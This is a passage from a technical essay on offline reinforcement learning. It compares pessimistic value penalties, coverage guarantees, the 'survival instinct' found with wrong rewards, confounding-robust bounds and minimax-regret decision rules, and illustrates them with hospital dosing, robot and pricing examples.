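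Disagreement among the networks is only a proxy for uncertainty. If all the networks learned from low-risk and medium-risk patients and extended the same gentle slope to high-risk ones, their predictions would agree, and MOReL would classify those high-risk cases as known. The choice of threshold therefore matters for the same reason as the smoothness limit.

### A harmless drug and a lethal one

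A harmless vitamin tablet and a drug that would kill everyone who took it both have a count of zero if no doctor has ever given either to a high-risk patient. The square-root penalty therefore gives both a value of −50. MOReL sends both to the same terminal state if its networks make conflicting predictions about both. With a table of values, Conservative Q-Learning starts both drugs at the same value and lowers those values at the same rate. A neural network might give them different values, but only because of how each resembles drugs that patients did receive.

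The value of −50 is not an estimate of harm. Doubling c would change it to −100 without changing anything about the patients, and the harm rates of both drugs could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Pessimism resembles judging each drug by the bad end of its worst-case bounds, but the penalty need not be a valid bound. The algorithm can therefore avoid both drugs without estimating the harm of either. A hospital wants it to avoid the lethal drug, but if it also avoids the vitamin tablet, patients miss any benefit the tablet might have had without anyone finding out.

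Even this protection can fail if the penalty is too small. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients with some illness die under the only recorded treatment, which gives it a value of −70. Untried drugs valued at −50 would rank above it, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing the vitamin tablet over the lethal drug. The sickest sepsis patients were in a similar position, since many had died despite aggressive treatment. An untried action is certain to be rejected only if at least one recorded alternative has a higher pessimistic value.

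### Competing with what the record covers

Low estimates come with a guarantee, which Jiang and Xie first derive for a single decision. Suppose no low estimate is above the true value. The chosen action is then worth at least its own low estimate, which is at least as high as the low estimate of any alternative b. So choosing it instead of b costs at most

true value of b − low estimate of b.

With pessimism, the limit on how much worse the algorithm's choice can be than a given action depends only on that action's value and its low estimate. If the hospital's record is accurate, the dose is worth 5 for medium-risk patients and has a low estimate of 2.1, so the algorithm's choice for them is at most 2.9 worse than the dose. If an untried drug would be worth 8 and has a low estimate of −50, the limit is 58, which is too large to be useful. Without pessimism, the loss depends on the largest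 error about any action, so the record would have to cover every action well.

For sequences of decisions, the review gives a similar guarantee against any comparison policy. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of it by at most a constant times

V / (1 − γ) × √(C × log(K/δ) / n),

where V is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded steps, K grows with the number of policies and value functions under consideration, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy meets some combination of situation and action and how often that combination occurs in the record. If the policy spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 1% of the record, C is at least 10, and the same guarantee takes ten times as many records as it would with a C of 1. If the policy does anything that the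 demonstrators never did, C is infinite.

The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any comparison policy that the data cover well, even if the best policy isn't one of them. The proof requires that the algorithm's candidate functions include the true value function of every policy it considers. They must also include the result of applying one step of the comparison policy's value calculation to any candidate.

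Learning is easier when the demonstrators are careful and skilled. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the n records come almost entirely from an optimal policy, the learned policy's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, so ten times as many records cut it tenfold rather than about threefold. But this guarantee covers only reward, and only relative to policies that the records cover well. If every such policy in a hospital injures 3% of patients, the learned policy may injure 3% too.

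### When coverage is not enough

Many practical methods, including Conservative Q-Learning, try to learn only the value function of the best policy, not one for every candidate policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, February 2026) proves that good coverage of the best policy is not sufficient for this approach, even when the correct value function is one of only four candidates and those candidates pass the usual one-step consistency requirement.

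The example begins with a choice between two actions. One yields slightly more reward on average and leads, through a large group of intermediate states, to a situation B in which the demonstrators' usual action earns the full reward. The other leads through a different group to a situation A, in which one of two actions that nobody has ever taken earns the full reward. Every candidate function gives all the intermediate states the same value, because somebody who knew the right action could earn the full reward from any of them. An algorithm can therefore estimate the value of each first action almost exactly and still be unable to determine which one leads to a situation where it can identify the right action.

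The data do contain clues. The first rewards differ by a small amount Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² records to detect. The algorithm could instead trace where each first move leads. But the data consist of separate steps, so it would have to find the same intermediate state in two kinds of record, once after the first move and once before A or B. As in the birthday problem, such matches are rare until the number of records approaches the square root of the number of states. With a trillion states and a Δ of 0.001, either method needs on the order of a million records, and adding states and shrinking Δ can make the example as hard as one likes. Liu and colleagues prove a similar limit for logs of complete episodes.

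This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, which assumed candidates for the value of every policy. But an algorithm may estimate the best possible value of each situation almost exactly and still be unable to identify which policy is safe to use. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the difficulty of estimating values from the difficulty of using those estimates to decide. One condition that makes deciding easier is a clear gap between the best action and the runner-up in every situation. Each of their three conditions for deciding can be paired with each of three for estimation, and seven of the nine pairings are new. The framework also yields the first guarantees for Conservative Q-Learning beyond problems small enough to store every value in a table.

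### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps an agent close to the recorded actions, those actions may matter more than the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In standard datasets of simulated robot behaviour, they replaced the reward at each step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms.

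The hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward quickly without falling over. The walker has the same goal but two legs, while a fall does not end the cheetah's episode. The table gives results for ATAC, an algorithm that evaluates policies with deliberately unfavourable value functions. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

| Source of the data | Demonstrators | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
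|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, half-trained and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

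In the second row, agents trained on useless or reversed rewards did better than agents trained on the correct rewards, and about twice as well as the demonstrators. They also stayed upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps in an episode, compared with 457 for the demonstrators. The first row is even stranger, because the demonstrators fell after 22 steps on average, yet an agent rewarded most for doing badly stayed up for 959.

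Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". An episode in these data ends when the robot falls, so states that lead to a fall also lead outside the recorded data. A pessimistic algorithm gives low values to anything that leaves the recorded data, now or later, so it learns to keep its balance without any reward for it. Plain imitation ignores what happens later and copies the recorded action in each state, even if the episode was about to end. On the half-trained hopper data, imitation scored 53.3.

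The effect weakens in the last three rows. The "many policies" hopper data contain many ways of staying up, good and bad, and the agent needs a proper reward to tell them apart. Every cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so staying within the record does not indicate speed. More varied data, which analysts usually want, can therefore make an algorithm more vulnerable to a bad reward.

The researchers also tried 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Imitation reached a target 59% of the time, while ATAC reached it 86% of the time with the true reward and 81% to 83% with the wrong ones. Imitation opened a drawer 88% of the time, but ATAC opened it only 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zero rewards. The researchers had changed these tasks so that an episode ended at success, which pessimistic algorithms treat as a place where the robot can stay safely forever. In the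 original version, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and the data generally lack this helpful pattern.

Two design choices favour the striking results. For each data set and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of an algorithm and kept the one with the best true score. An analyst with only the wrong rewards couldn't do that. They also removed the falls from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards. Otherwise, the data would have included lying on the ground, and an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. The fourth column of the table shows that this removal alone raised the score on the random-action data from 5.6 to 18.8, even with the true reward.

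Removing the falls may also explain some of the failures. On the half-trained walker data, Conservative Q-Learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were removed, so the low scores may have little to do with the rewards. An algorithm can also be insensitive to reward without being pessimistic. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from recorded sequences and a requested total reward, has no pessimism built in, and it scored 62 to 64 on the half-trained hopper data whichever rewards it was given.

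### Conditions for the survival instinct

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximising the recorded reward while forbidden to leave the record. For this to produce good behaviour with a wrong reward, the data must have what they call a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the record and nearly maximises the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible by the true one. The theorem also requires that rewards are bounded, that some policy can stay within the record indefinitely, and that leaving the record very slightly can't bring a large gain. Finally, the record must adequately cover the best policy that stays within it.

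Under these conditions, the learned policy is close to optimal and has only a small chance of leaving the record. If the record contains only safe states, the policy will therefore rarely reach an unsafe one, whatever the rewards. The hopper results show that the demonstrators don't have to be experts. Nobody has to estimate how much harm an unsafe state would do.

Whether these conditions hold can depend on how people end an episode. If a log of automated driving ends each time a human operator takes over, a pessimistic algorithm will avoid the states just before a takeover, because they lead to situations the log doesn't cover. If the log continues through the rescue, the risky action that made the takeover necessary looks familiar and appears to turn out well.

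Li and colleagues warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour. They give racial and gender bias as examples, and note that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove such bias. If every loan officer refuses applicants from one district, a pessimistic lender trained on their decisions will go on refusing those applicants. Raising the reward for each repaid loan wouldn't change this, because the data contains no loans in that district to attach the reward to.

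The effect has some independent support. In a 2023 paper on learning from preferences, Shin, Dragan and Brown also found that offline algorithms could learn well from zero or random rewards on the same family of robot data. They suspected that on expert data the algorithms were just imitating the experts. Li and colleagues learned of that work only after submitting their own. Their theory supports the suspicion for experts and also covers poor demonstrators.

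### Learning from recorded violations

Researchers in *offline safe reinforcement learning* instead measure danger directly. Each step in their data has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 if the robot touched a hazard and 0 if it didn't. The algorithm learns to predict a policy's total cost in the same way as its total reward, then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit. The predicted cost is an estimate of harm, so the algorithm needs examples of harm to learn it.

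According to Li and colleagues, the offline Safety Gymnasium collection, published in 2023, focuses on learning from a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour. The benchmark tests each algorithm at three limits on the total cost per episode (20, 40 and 80), so a good algorithm has to recognise moderately unsafe episodes as well as safe ones. A cautious hospital's records would be a poor substitute. If every recorded cost is zero, a model that predicts zero for all actions fits the data perfectly, even though it rates a lethal drug as safe as a vitamin tablet.

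To test pessimism without examples of violations, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a cost from 16 of these data sets and ran two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. One of them, ATAC, kept the total cost within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, which had the full data and knew the limit, did so on 7. However, on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were between 2.8 and 6 times the limit. The limit was about 34 per episode, so a policy counted as "safe" could still commit violations. The researchers again used true results to choose the settings.

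Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, argue that expected-cost limits are too soft for systems in which a single violation is unacceptable, and that existing methods often struggle when unsafe steps are rare or missing. Their own method learns a barrier function B, which should be positive wherever the system can still avoid failure and negative wherever it can't. The analyst supplies a function ℓ that measures how far each state is from failure. The basic rule is

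B(state) = the smaller of ℓ(state) and the best B(next state).

A car that is too close to a wall to stop has a positive ℓ but a negative B. Finding the best next state normally requires considering actions that nobody took. Tayal and colleagues avoid this by fitting B towards the upper end of the next-state values in the record, using a method that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. At run time, a filter changes the agent's intended action as little as possible while keeping B from falling too fast.

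In a simulated driving task with one obstacle, imitating the recorded behaviour was safe in 49% of episodes, and adding the new filter raised this to 98%. Another version, which used a learned model of the car to evaluate unrecorded actions, was unsafe in 5.4% of episodes, compared with 1.7% for the version that kept to recorded actions.

The same experiment gives some later evidence about the survival instinct, although Tayal and colleagues didn't design it as a test of that. Two of the methods they compared, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE, discourage departures from the recorded behaviour and also try to limit safety violations, yet they were safe in only 65% and 69% of episodes. The recorded behaviour included unsafe driving, so staying close to it didn't keep them safe. Similarly, a hopper trained on data that include falls can fall without departing from the data.

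V-OCBF therefore needs records that include accidents. If every recorded episode were safe, ℓ would be positive throughout the data, and the algorithm would fit B only to positive values. No training target would indicate that failure was unavoidable from any state, and B could be negative outside the record only through extrapolation.

The 2026 method by Zhang, Chou and Chiu trains without any unsafe data by treating an altered demonstration as unsafe if it would have earned more reward than the original. But this depends on knowing the true reward. With the zero rewards that worked so well for the hopper, no altered demonstration would earn more than the original, and the method would label nothing unsafe.

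## Bounds and pessimism compared

The hospital's record is consistent with any injury rate from 0% to 100% for high-risk patients. Someone who reports worst-case bounds states that range, while a pessimistic algorithm just gives the dose a low value. Under narrow conditions, that low value is one end of the range.

### One decision and unlimited data

Suppose the hospital makes one decision per patient, has unlimited records and has no hidden confounding. An injury counts as −1 and anything else as 0. A penalty that shrinks as records accumulate has vanished for every action the doctors took, so the pessimistic value of the dose is its true value, −0.01 for low-risk patients and −0.03 for medium-risk ones. If the algorithm values untried actions at their worst possible outcome, the dose gets −1 for high-risk patients. The value of giving everyone the dose is then

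0.6 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.03) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.115.

That is a harm rate of 11.5%, the harmful end of the range from 1.5% to 11.5%.

Practical algorithms seldom meet these conditions, even with unlimited data. A square-root penalty gives an untried action a value of −c, which matches the bound only if c happens to be 1. MOReL's terminal state matches the bound only if its reward is the lowest possible. In the relapse example, the penalty put the dose's value for high-risk patients at −50 per 100, but the true value could have been as low as −92.

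### What the other end is for

The lower end of the range, 1.5%, was enough for a hospital with a 1% limit to reject the policy. The pessimistic value alone is not enough, because −0.115 could describe either a dose known to injure 11.5% of patients or one known to injure 1.5% and untested on a tenth of patients. The hospital should abandon the first dose but might want a small trial of the second.

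The missing end reflects a difference in purpose. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, aimed at understanding the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, aimed at acting in it. Offline reinforcement learning falls between the two, since its users have a fixed log, like most economists, but want a good decision rule. One low number is often enough to choose between a dose and no dose, but not to tell a regulator how dangerous the dose is.

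### Sampling error and missing identification

Pessimism and bounds also allow for different kinds of error. The usual pessimistic penalty allows for a finite sample. In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) distinguish this kind of allowance from a limit on hidden confounding, which they note cannot be tested with observational data.

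The difference matters most for common actions. In the example of the sturdy-looking medium-risk patients, the algorithm approved a dose whose true net benefit was −0.4. For increasing numbers of records, the table compares the pessimistic value with the range of net benefits that a Γ of 3 allows.

| Medium-risk patients dosed | Pessimistic value | Range with Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.1 | −0.4 to 6.8 |
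| 30,000 | 4.7 | −0.4 to 6.8 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0 | −0.4 to 6.8 |

The pessimistic value moves further from the truth, while the range includes the true value in every row and never gets narrower.

Bounds have the opposite weakness if the analyst treats recorded rates as exact. If the doctors had dosed only one medium-risk patient, who was unharmed, the recorded injury rate would be zero, and multiplying it by any Γ would still give zero. A penalty of 50 for a count of one would have stopped the algorithm from choosing the dose. An analyst who wants both protections has to put a confidence interval around the bounds.

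Γ is also easier to argue about than a penalty. Doctors can discuss whether their impressions could have tripled a patient's odds, but they can't say much about whether c should be 20 or 50, and engineers usually settle such numbers by trying several. This advantage is limited, since some penalties come from a stated confidence level, and Hess and colleagues got their best results in the stroke data with a Γ of 24, which had little to do with the confounding they had created. Using bounds also doesn't require less caution. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues used them to keep the existing rule unless the worst case favoured a change.

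### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose each patient faces ten decisions, and the doctors agree with the target policy half the time at each one, independently. They then follow the policy throughout for (1/2)^10 of patients, or about 0.1%. If the injury shows only at the end, the records lack the relevant outcome for everyone else, so the worst-case range is about 99.9 percentage points wide, however many patients the records cover.

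A pessimistic algorithm learns from single steps, so it can join the start of one patient's record to the end of another's if both passed through the same state. It therefore doesn't need records that match throughout. But this works only if the recorded state includes everything that both influenced the doctors and affects what happens next. The algorithm avoids the 99.9-point range by assuming no hidden confounding at any of the ten steps.

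Sensitivity analysis relaxes that assumption, but the uncertainty this adds can multiply with every step. Suppose Γ is 2 and the recorded odds of following the policy are 1 to 1 at every step. Vulnerable patients could then have odds of 1 to 2 and follow it only a third of the time. Each vulnerable patient who follows it at one step would therefore represent 1.5 times as many people as under the recorded odds. Over ten steps the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. If vulnerable patients were instead more likely to follow the policy, the factor could be 0.75 per step and about 0.06 over ten. The table assumes an injury rate of 0.5% among patients who followed the policy throughout.

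| Number of steps | Share of records that follow the policy throughout | Possible injury rate under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.12% to 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 29% |

The ratio between the two ends doubles with each step, so it passes 1,000 at the tenth step. Kallus and Zhou (2020) warn in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that without restrictions on how hidden factors change over time, an analyst may have to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely conservative if the decisions never end.

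The range grows so wide because the same vulnerable people are repeatedly missing from the record. If the hidden factor were independent at each step, the patients who reached step five would be no less vulnerable than anyone else. Suppose the recorded 0.5% consists of 0.05% at each of the ten steps. A Γ of 2 would stretch each step's rate to between about 0.04% and 0.075%. The errors would add rather than multiply, so the total would be between 0.4% and 0.8%, the same range as if there were only one step.

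Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, calculate how fast the error grows when hidden factors are "memoryless" in this sense. They write Γ as 1 + ε, let each of H steps earn a reward between 0 and 1, and assume that hidden factors affect the next state but not the reward directly. They construct two worlds that produce identical data but in which the same policy's value differs by 2εH, so no method can avoid an error of that order. They also show that three methods keep the error to the order of εH². H is squared because a hidden factor can shift the chances of the next state by roughly ε at each of the H steps, and each shift can lose as much as all the remaining reward, which is at most H. Doubling the number of decisions therefore at most quadruples the worst error, whereas in the table above, going from five steps to ten widened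 the ratio from 32 to 1,024.

Both assumptions are needed. Kausik and colleagues show that without a limit on Γ, the error can be of order H, which is as large as the total reward, even with memoryless factors. If the factors persist, a standard method that estimates a policy's value one step at a time can also be wrong by that much, even if the doctors ignored the hidden factor. The one hopeful exception is when each person has a single fixed trait, such as an unrecorded genetic condition, because an analyst may then be able to sort the records into groups that seem to share the trait and evaluate the policy in each group.

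Kallus and Zhou use a slightly different condition. Among people in the same recorded state, the mix of hidden factors must be the same under the target policy as under the demonstrators. Fresh accidents satisfy this condition. They list a fixed trait for each person as another example, but the vulnerable patients in the table break the condition. This is because those patients become rarer among the people who have followed the policy so far, which wouldn't happen if everyone followed it.

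The assumption that hidden factors have no memory can be a poor fit for medicine. A patient's frailty persists from one decision to the next, and Kausik and colleagues themselves say that hidden factors with memory are often the more appropriate assumption in healthcare. An analyst who reports narrow bounds over many decisions relies at least as much on the no-memory assumption as on the value of Γ.

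### The causal Bellman equation

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build worst-case bounds into Q-learning. Their causal version of the Bellman equation, the rule behind Q-learning's targets, gives a lower limit Q(s, x) on the value of taking action x in state s:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [R(s, x) + γ × average over next states s′ of V(s′)] + (1 − P(x | s)) × [a + γ × lowest V of any state].

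Here V(s) is the highest Q(s, x) in state s, and P(x | s) is how often the demonstrators took action x there. The first bracket is the usual Q-learning target. R is the average recorded reward, and the average over next states uses the recorded states that followed the action. The second bracket covers the occasions when the demonstrators did something else. Nobody knows what action x would have done then, so the equation uses the lowest possible reward, a, followed by a move to the worst state.

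With a single decision there is no next state, so the equation reduces to a worst-case bound. The doctors gave the dose to a tenth of medium-risk patients and injured 3% of those they treated, so the dose's value is 0.1 × (−0.03) + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.903. This matches the 90.3% at the top of the medium-risk group's range.

Setting P(x | s) to zero removes the first bracket, and all that remains is

Q(s, x) = a + γ × lowest V of any state.

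This expression doesn't depend on the action or the state in which it might be taken, so the vitamin tablet and the lethal drug get the same value, as they do in MOReL. However, nobody has to choose that value by hand, and no recorded action can rank below it, because recorded rewards are never lower than a and recorded next states are never worse than the worst state.

The equation heavily penalises any action the demonstrators took only sometimes. In a game where every recorded step earns 1 point and a dead end earns nothing, playing forever without reaching the dead end is worth 100 when γ is 0.99. If the demonstrators chose each of two actions half the time, the lower limit for both is about 1, because the equation assigns half the weight to the dead end at every step. For an action they took 99% of the time, the limit is about 50. An algorithm that maximises this limit will therefore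 strongly favour whatever the demonstrators usually did.

Li and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the equation converges to a valid lower bound if the demonstrators sometimes take every action in every state. The proof therefore doesn't cover actions the demonstrators never took in a given state, though the formula still produces a number for them. Li and colleagues also assume that hidden factors are drawn afresh at each step.

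### Twelve games with part of the screen hidden

To test the method, Li and colleagues hid parts of the screen in twelve Atari video games. The demonstrator was a skilled program that could see the whole screen, while the learner saw only the parts that weren't hidden. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, they hid the opponent. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so to a learner that couldn't see the opponent, shots to the centre looked much better than they were.

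They compared their method with a standard deep Q-learning program trained on the same demonstrations, a version of that program with memory, and a program that learned by playing the masked games itself. The table shows average scores after a million steps of training. The last two rows come from a second set of experiments with a stronger demonstrator.

| Game | Demonstrator | Standard program, same demonstrations | Causal method |
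|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Boxing, stronger demonstrator | 100 | −7.6 | −16.9 |
| Asterix, stronger demonstrator | 250,182 | 369 | 586 |

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 1. With the first demonstrator, the causal method averaged 1.04 and beat the demonstrator in seven games, while the other three programs averaged 0.13 or less. With the stronger demonstrator, the causal method averaged 0.55 and the others averaged about zero.

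The method failed in Boxing because of a lack of overlap. The researchers had hidden the right half of the ring, where the stronger demonstrator tended to fight, so the learner saw no useful behaviour in the visible half. When they hid the left half instead, the method scored a perfect 100.

These striking gains don't show that bounds work better than pessimism, because none of the rival programs was a pessimistic offline algorithm. None simply imitated the demonstrator either, and imitation might explain a good part of the success, since the equation so strongly favours the demonstrators' usual actions. The learner also kept requesting new demonstrations, mixed with some random moves, so it wasn't limited to a fixed log. The games break the assumption behind the guarantee, since a hidden opponent in Pong doesn't jump to a fresh random position at every step. It is encouraging that the method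 worked anyway, but the theory doesn't explain why it did. The program that learned by playing might also have caught up, since it usually began to improve after about three million steps.

### Choosing under a range

A range alone doesn't determine which action to choose. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to choose. An optimist picks the action with the highest upper end. A pessimist picks the one with the highest lower end, which the paper connects with the principle "do no harm". The third way, which economists call *minimax regret*, is to minimise the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong action.

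Suppose each dose given to the 1,000 high-risk patients is worth 0.05 and each injury is worth −1. If the injury rate is h, dosing a patient is worth 0.05 − h on average, which could be anything from −0.95 to 0.05. Withholding the dose is worth zero, which is better than −0.95, so under the worst-case rule the hospital doses none of them.

To apply minimax regret, suppose the hospital doses a randomly chosen share f of the group. If the dose turns out to be harmless, the hospital should have dosed everyone, and it has lost 0.05 × (1 − f) per patient. If the dose injures everyone, the hospital should have dosed nobody, and it has lost 0.95 × f. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal:

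0.05 × (1 − f) = 0.95 × f, so f = 0.05.

The hospital would dose 5% of the group, or 50 people.

| Rule | High-risk patients dosed | Largest possible regret, in harms |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1,000 | 950 |
| Worst case | 0 | 50 |
| Minimax regret, same treatment for everyone | 0 | 50 |
| Minimax regret, random split allowed | 50 | 47.5 |

The random split lowers the largest regret only from 50 to 47.5, and to achieve this the hospital gives 50 people a dose whose harm it knows nothing about. If the dose is harmless, those 50 doses are worth 2.5 in total.

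The doses would also produce data, which the calculation ignores. Fifty clean doses would bring the upper limit on h down to 5.8%. The dose is worth giving only if h is below 5%, so the hospital would need 59 clean doses to justify it. When h could be anything, the share the rule recommends is always the benefit divided by the size of the harm, regardless of how much evidence the doses would provide. If a harm counted as −10 instead of −1, the hospital would dose five people, who would provide almost no evidence.

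Assumptions that narrow the range can sharply increase the share of the group dosed under minimax regret. If each step up in the risk score raises the injury rate by 0 to 5 percentage points, h is between 3% and 8%, and dosing is worth between −0.03 and 0.02. The hospital would still dose nobody under the worst-case rule, but it would now dose 40% of the group under minimax regret.

### Prices that nobody charged

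Bian, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Two Cities*, compare these rules for a seller with a fixed stock to sell over several periods. The seller's records omit some prices, possibly including the best one. They assume that a higher price never increases demand, so demand at an untried price must lie between demand at the next higher and next lower prices in the records. Their bounds widen this range to allow for sampling error.

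They test three methods. Ordinary pessimism considers only the prices in the record. A refined version considers every price and values each at the low end of its range. The "opportunistic" method applies minimax regret, with one fixed price for each situation rather than a random mixture. (They note that earlier work by Manski and by Cui found random choice to be optimal for a single decision, but consider fixed prices more natural for a shop.)

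Refined pessimism can normally select an untried price only when that price is higher than all the recorded ones. Suppose the record shows that at least 4 units sell at a price of 10, and nobody has tried a price of 8. At least 4 units must also sell at 8, but that guarantees revenue of only 32, compared with 40 at a price of 10. Bian and colleagues prove that whenever the lower limit on demand at an untried price comes from a higher recorded price, refined pessimism ranks the recorded price above the untried one, even if the untried one is better.

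The simulated shop starts with 15 units and sells over four periods. Average demand is 6 units at a price of 8, 4 units at 9 and 2.5 units at 10. Each method learned from 20 recorded selling seasons and was then tested on 5,000 new ones. In three of the five scenarios, the demonstrators never charged one of the prices. In the fourth they followed the best possible policy, and in the fifth the worst.

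The opportunistic method earned the most in four of the five scenarios. In the fifth, where the demonstrators were already optimal, all three methods did well. Refined pessimism did only modestly better than ordinary pessimism. The opportunistic method's results varied more than usual when the missing price was the lowest one. In that case, no lower price was available to cap demand, so the researchers set the cap at 1.5 times the highest recorded demand.

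A loose cap like this can mislead the method. In another example from the paper, true demand is 5 units at a price of 10 and 6 units at a price of 8, so the higher price earns more (50 versus 48). The record shows only that demand at a price of 10 is between 4 and 6 units. The seller has never charged 8, so demand at that price could be anywhere from 4 units to an assumed maximum of 10.

| Price | Possible revenue | Largest possible regret |
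|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 to 60 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| 8 (untried) | 32 to 80 | 60 − 32 = 28 |

Refined pessimism correctly picks 10, while minimax regret picks 8. Picking 8 costs the seller 2 out of 50, and the seller would discover the mistake within a few periods.

Theory doesn't show which rule is better. Bian and colleagues prove the same guarantee for both, with one part that shrinks as records accumulate and another that remains if the best price is missing. They suggest that a small company close to bankruptcy should prefer pessimism, and that a large one can take the risk of looking for opportunities.

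Applying the simulation results to the hospital would be a mistake. An untried price might earn far more than the known ones, and a bad guess costs some revenue. But an untried dose for high-risk patients could gain 0.05 or lose 0.95. Because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain, minimax regret without random splits gives the same answer as the worst-case rule.

### More than two treatments

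Hruza and colleagues extend minimax regret to any number of treatments. The largest possible loss from choosing a treatment is the highest upper bound among the other treatments minus the chosen treatment's lower bound, and the rule picks the treatment with the smallest such loss. Suppose drug A cures between 50% and 55% of patients and drug C cures between 40% and 85%. Choosing A could lose up to 35 percentage points (85 − 50) and choosing C up to 15 (55 − 40), so the rule picks C.

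If we add drug B, which cures between 45% and 80%, choosing C could forgo 40 points, because B might cure 80% while C cures 40%. The figure for A is still 35, so the rule switches from C to A, although neither drug has changed and nobody is going to use B. Anyone who thinks a choice between two drugs shouldn't depend on a third will find this hard to accept. The pessimist's rule picks A in both cases. It also follows from the formula that, ties aside, this version of minimax regret always picks either the pessimist's choice or the optimist's, rather than a compromise between them.

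In their simulations, the bounds came from an instrument, as in the comparison of strict and lenient clinicians. With no hidden confounding, a neural network that predicted outcomes and treated its predictions as correct did best. As hidden confounding grew, its agreement with the ideal choice fell to around 70%, and that of a method based on decision trees fell to about 57%. The methods based on bounds declined more slowly and did best at all but the lowest levels of confounding.

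The bound-based methods depended heavily on a good instrument. When the instrument had no influence on treatment, they did no better than methods that ignored confounding. Their performance also dropped abruptly when the number of treatments rose from three to four and the instrument still had only three levels. Hruza and colleagues computed the bounds from the true probabilities, which a real analyst would have to estimate. They tested only the minimax-regret version, so the results support using bounds under hidden confounding but don't show which decision rule works best.

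### When harm can't be undone

The best argument for the worst-case rule is that a fatal dose is permanent, while a hospital can still give a withheld dose next year. Minimax regret ignores this difference because it puts a missed benefit and an injury on the same scale and trades one against the other. The 50 people it selects could also object that the hospital has no evidence the dose is safe for them, and that it chose their number by balancing two extreme possibilities that nobody believes. Some actions, unlike giving a drug, can't be limited to a small share of people. An infectious organism released to 5% of a city could spread to the rest.

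The best argument for minimax regret is that withholding an untried action can also do irreversible harm. In the earlier example, an illness kills 70 of every 100 patients under the only recorded treatment, and an untried drug might kill all of them or none. Under the worst-case rule, the hospital will keep using the old treatment indefinitely, because 70 deaths are better than 100 and more data from the old treatment won't change that. Patients whom the new drug might have saved will keep dying, and their deaths are as permanent as any the drug could cause. Minimax regret instead recommends giving the new drug to 70% of patients.

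That's an alarming number for a drug that nobody has tried on high-risk patients, and it comes from assuming that the hospital chooses only once. A hospital that can wait between patients could give the first dose to one person and stop if that person is injured. If the dose injures everyone, one high-risk patient is hurt instead of 50. This precaution works only if the injury shows quickly. If the harm takes ten years to appear, all 50 patients could receive the dose before the first injury is seen.
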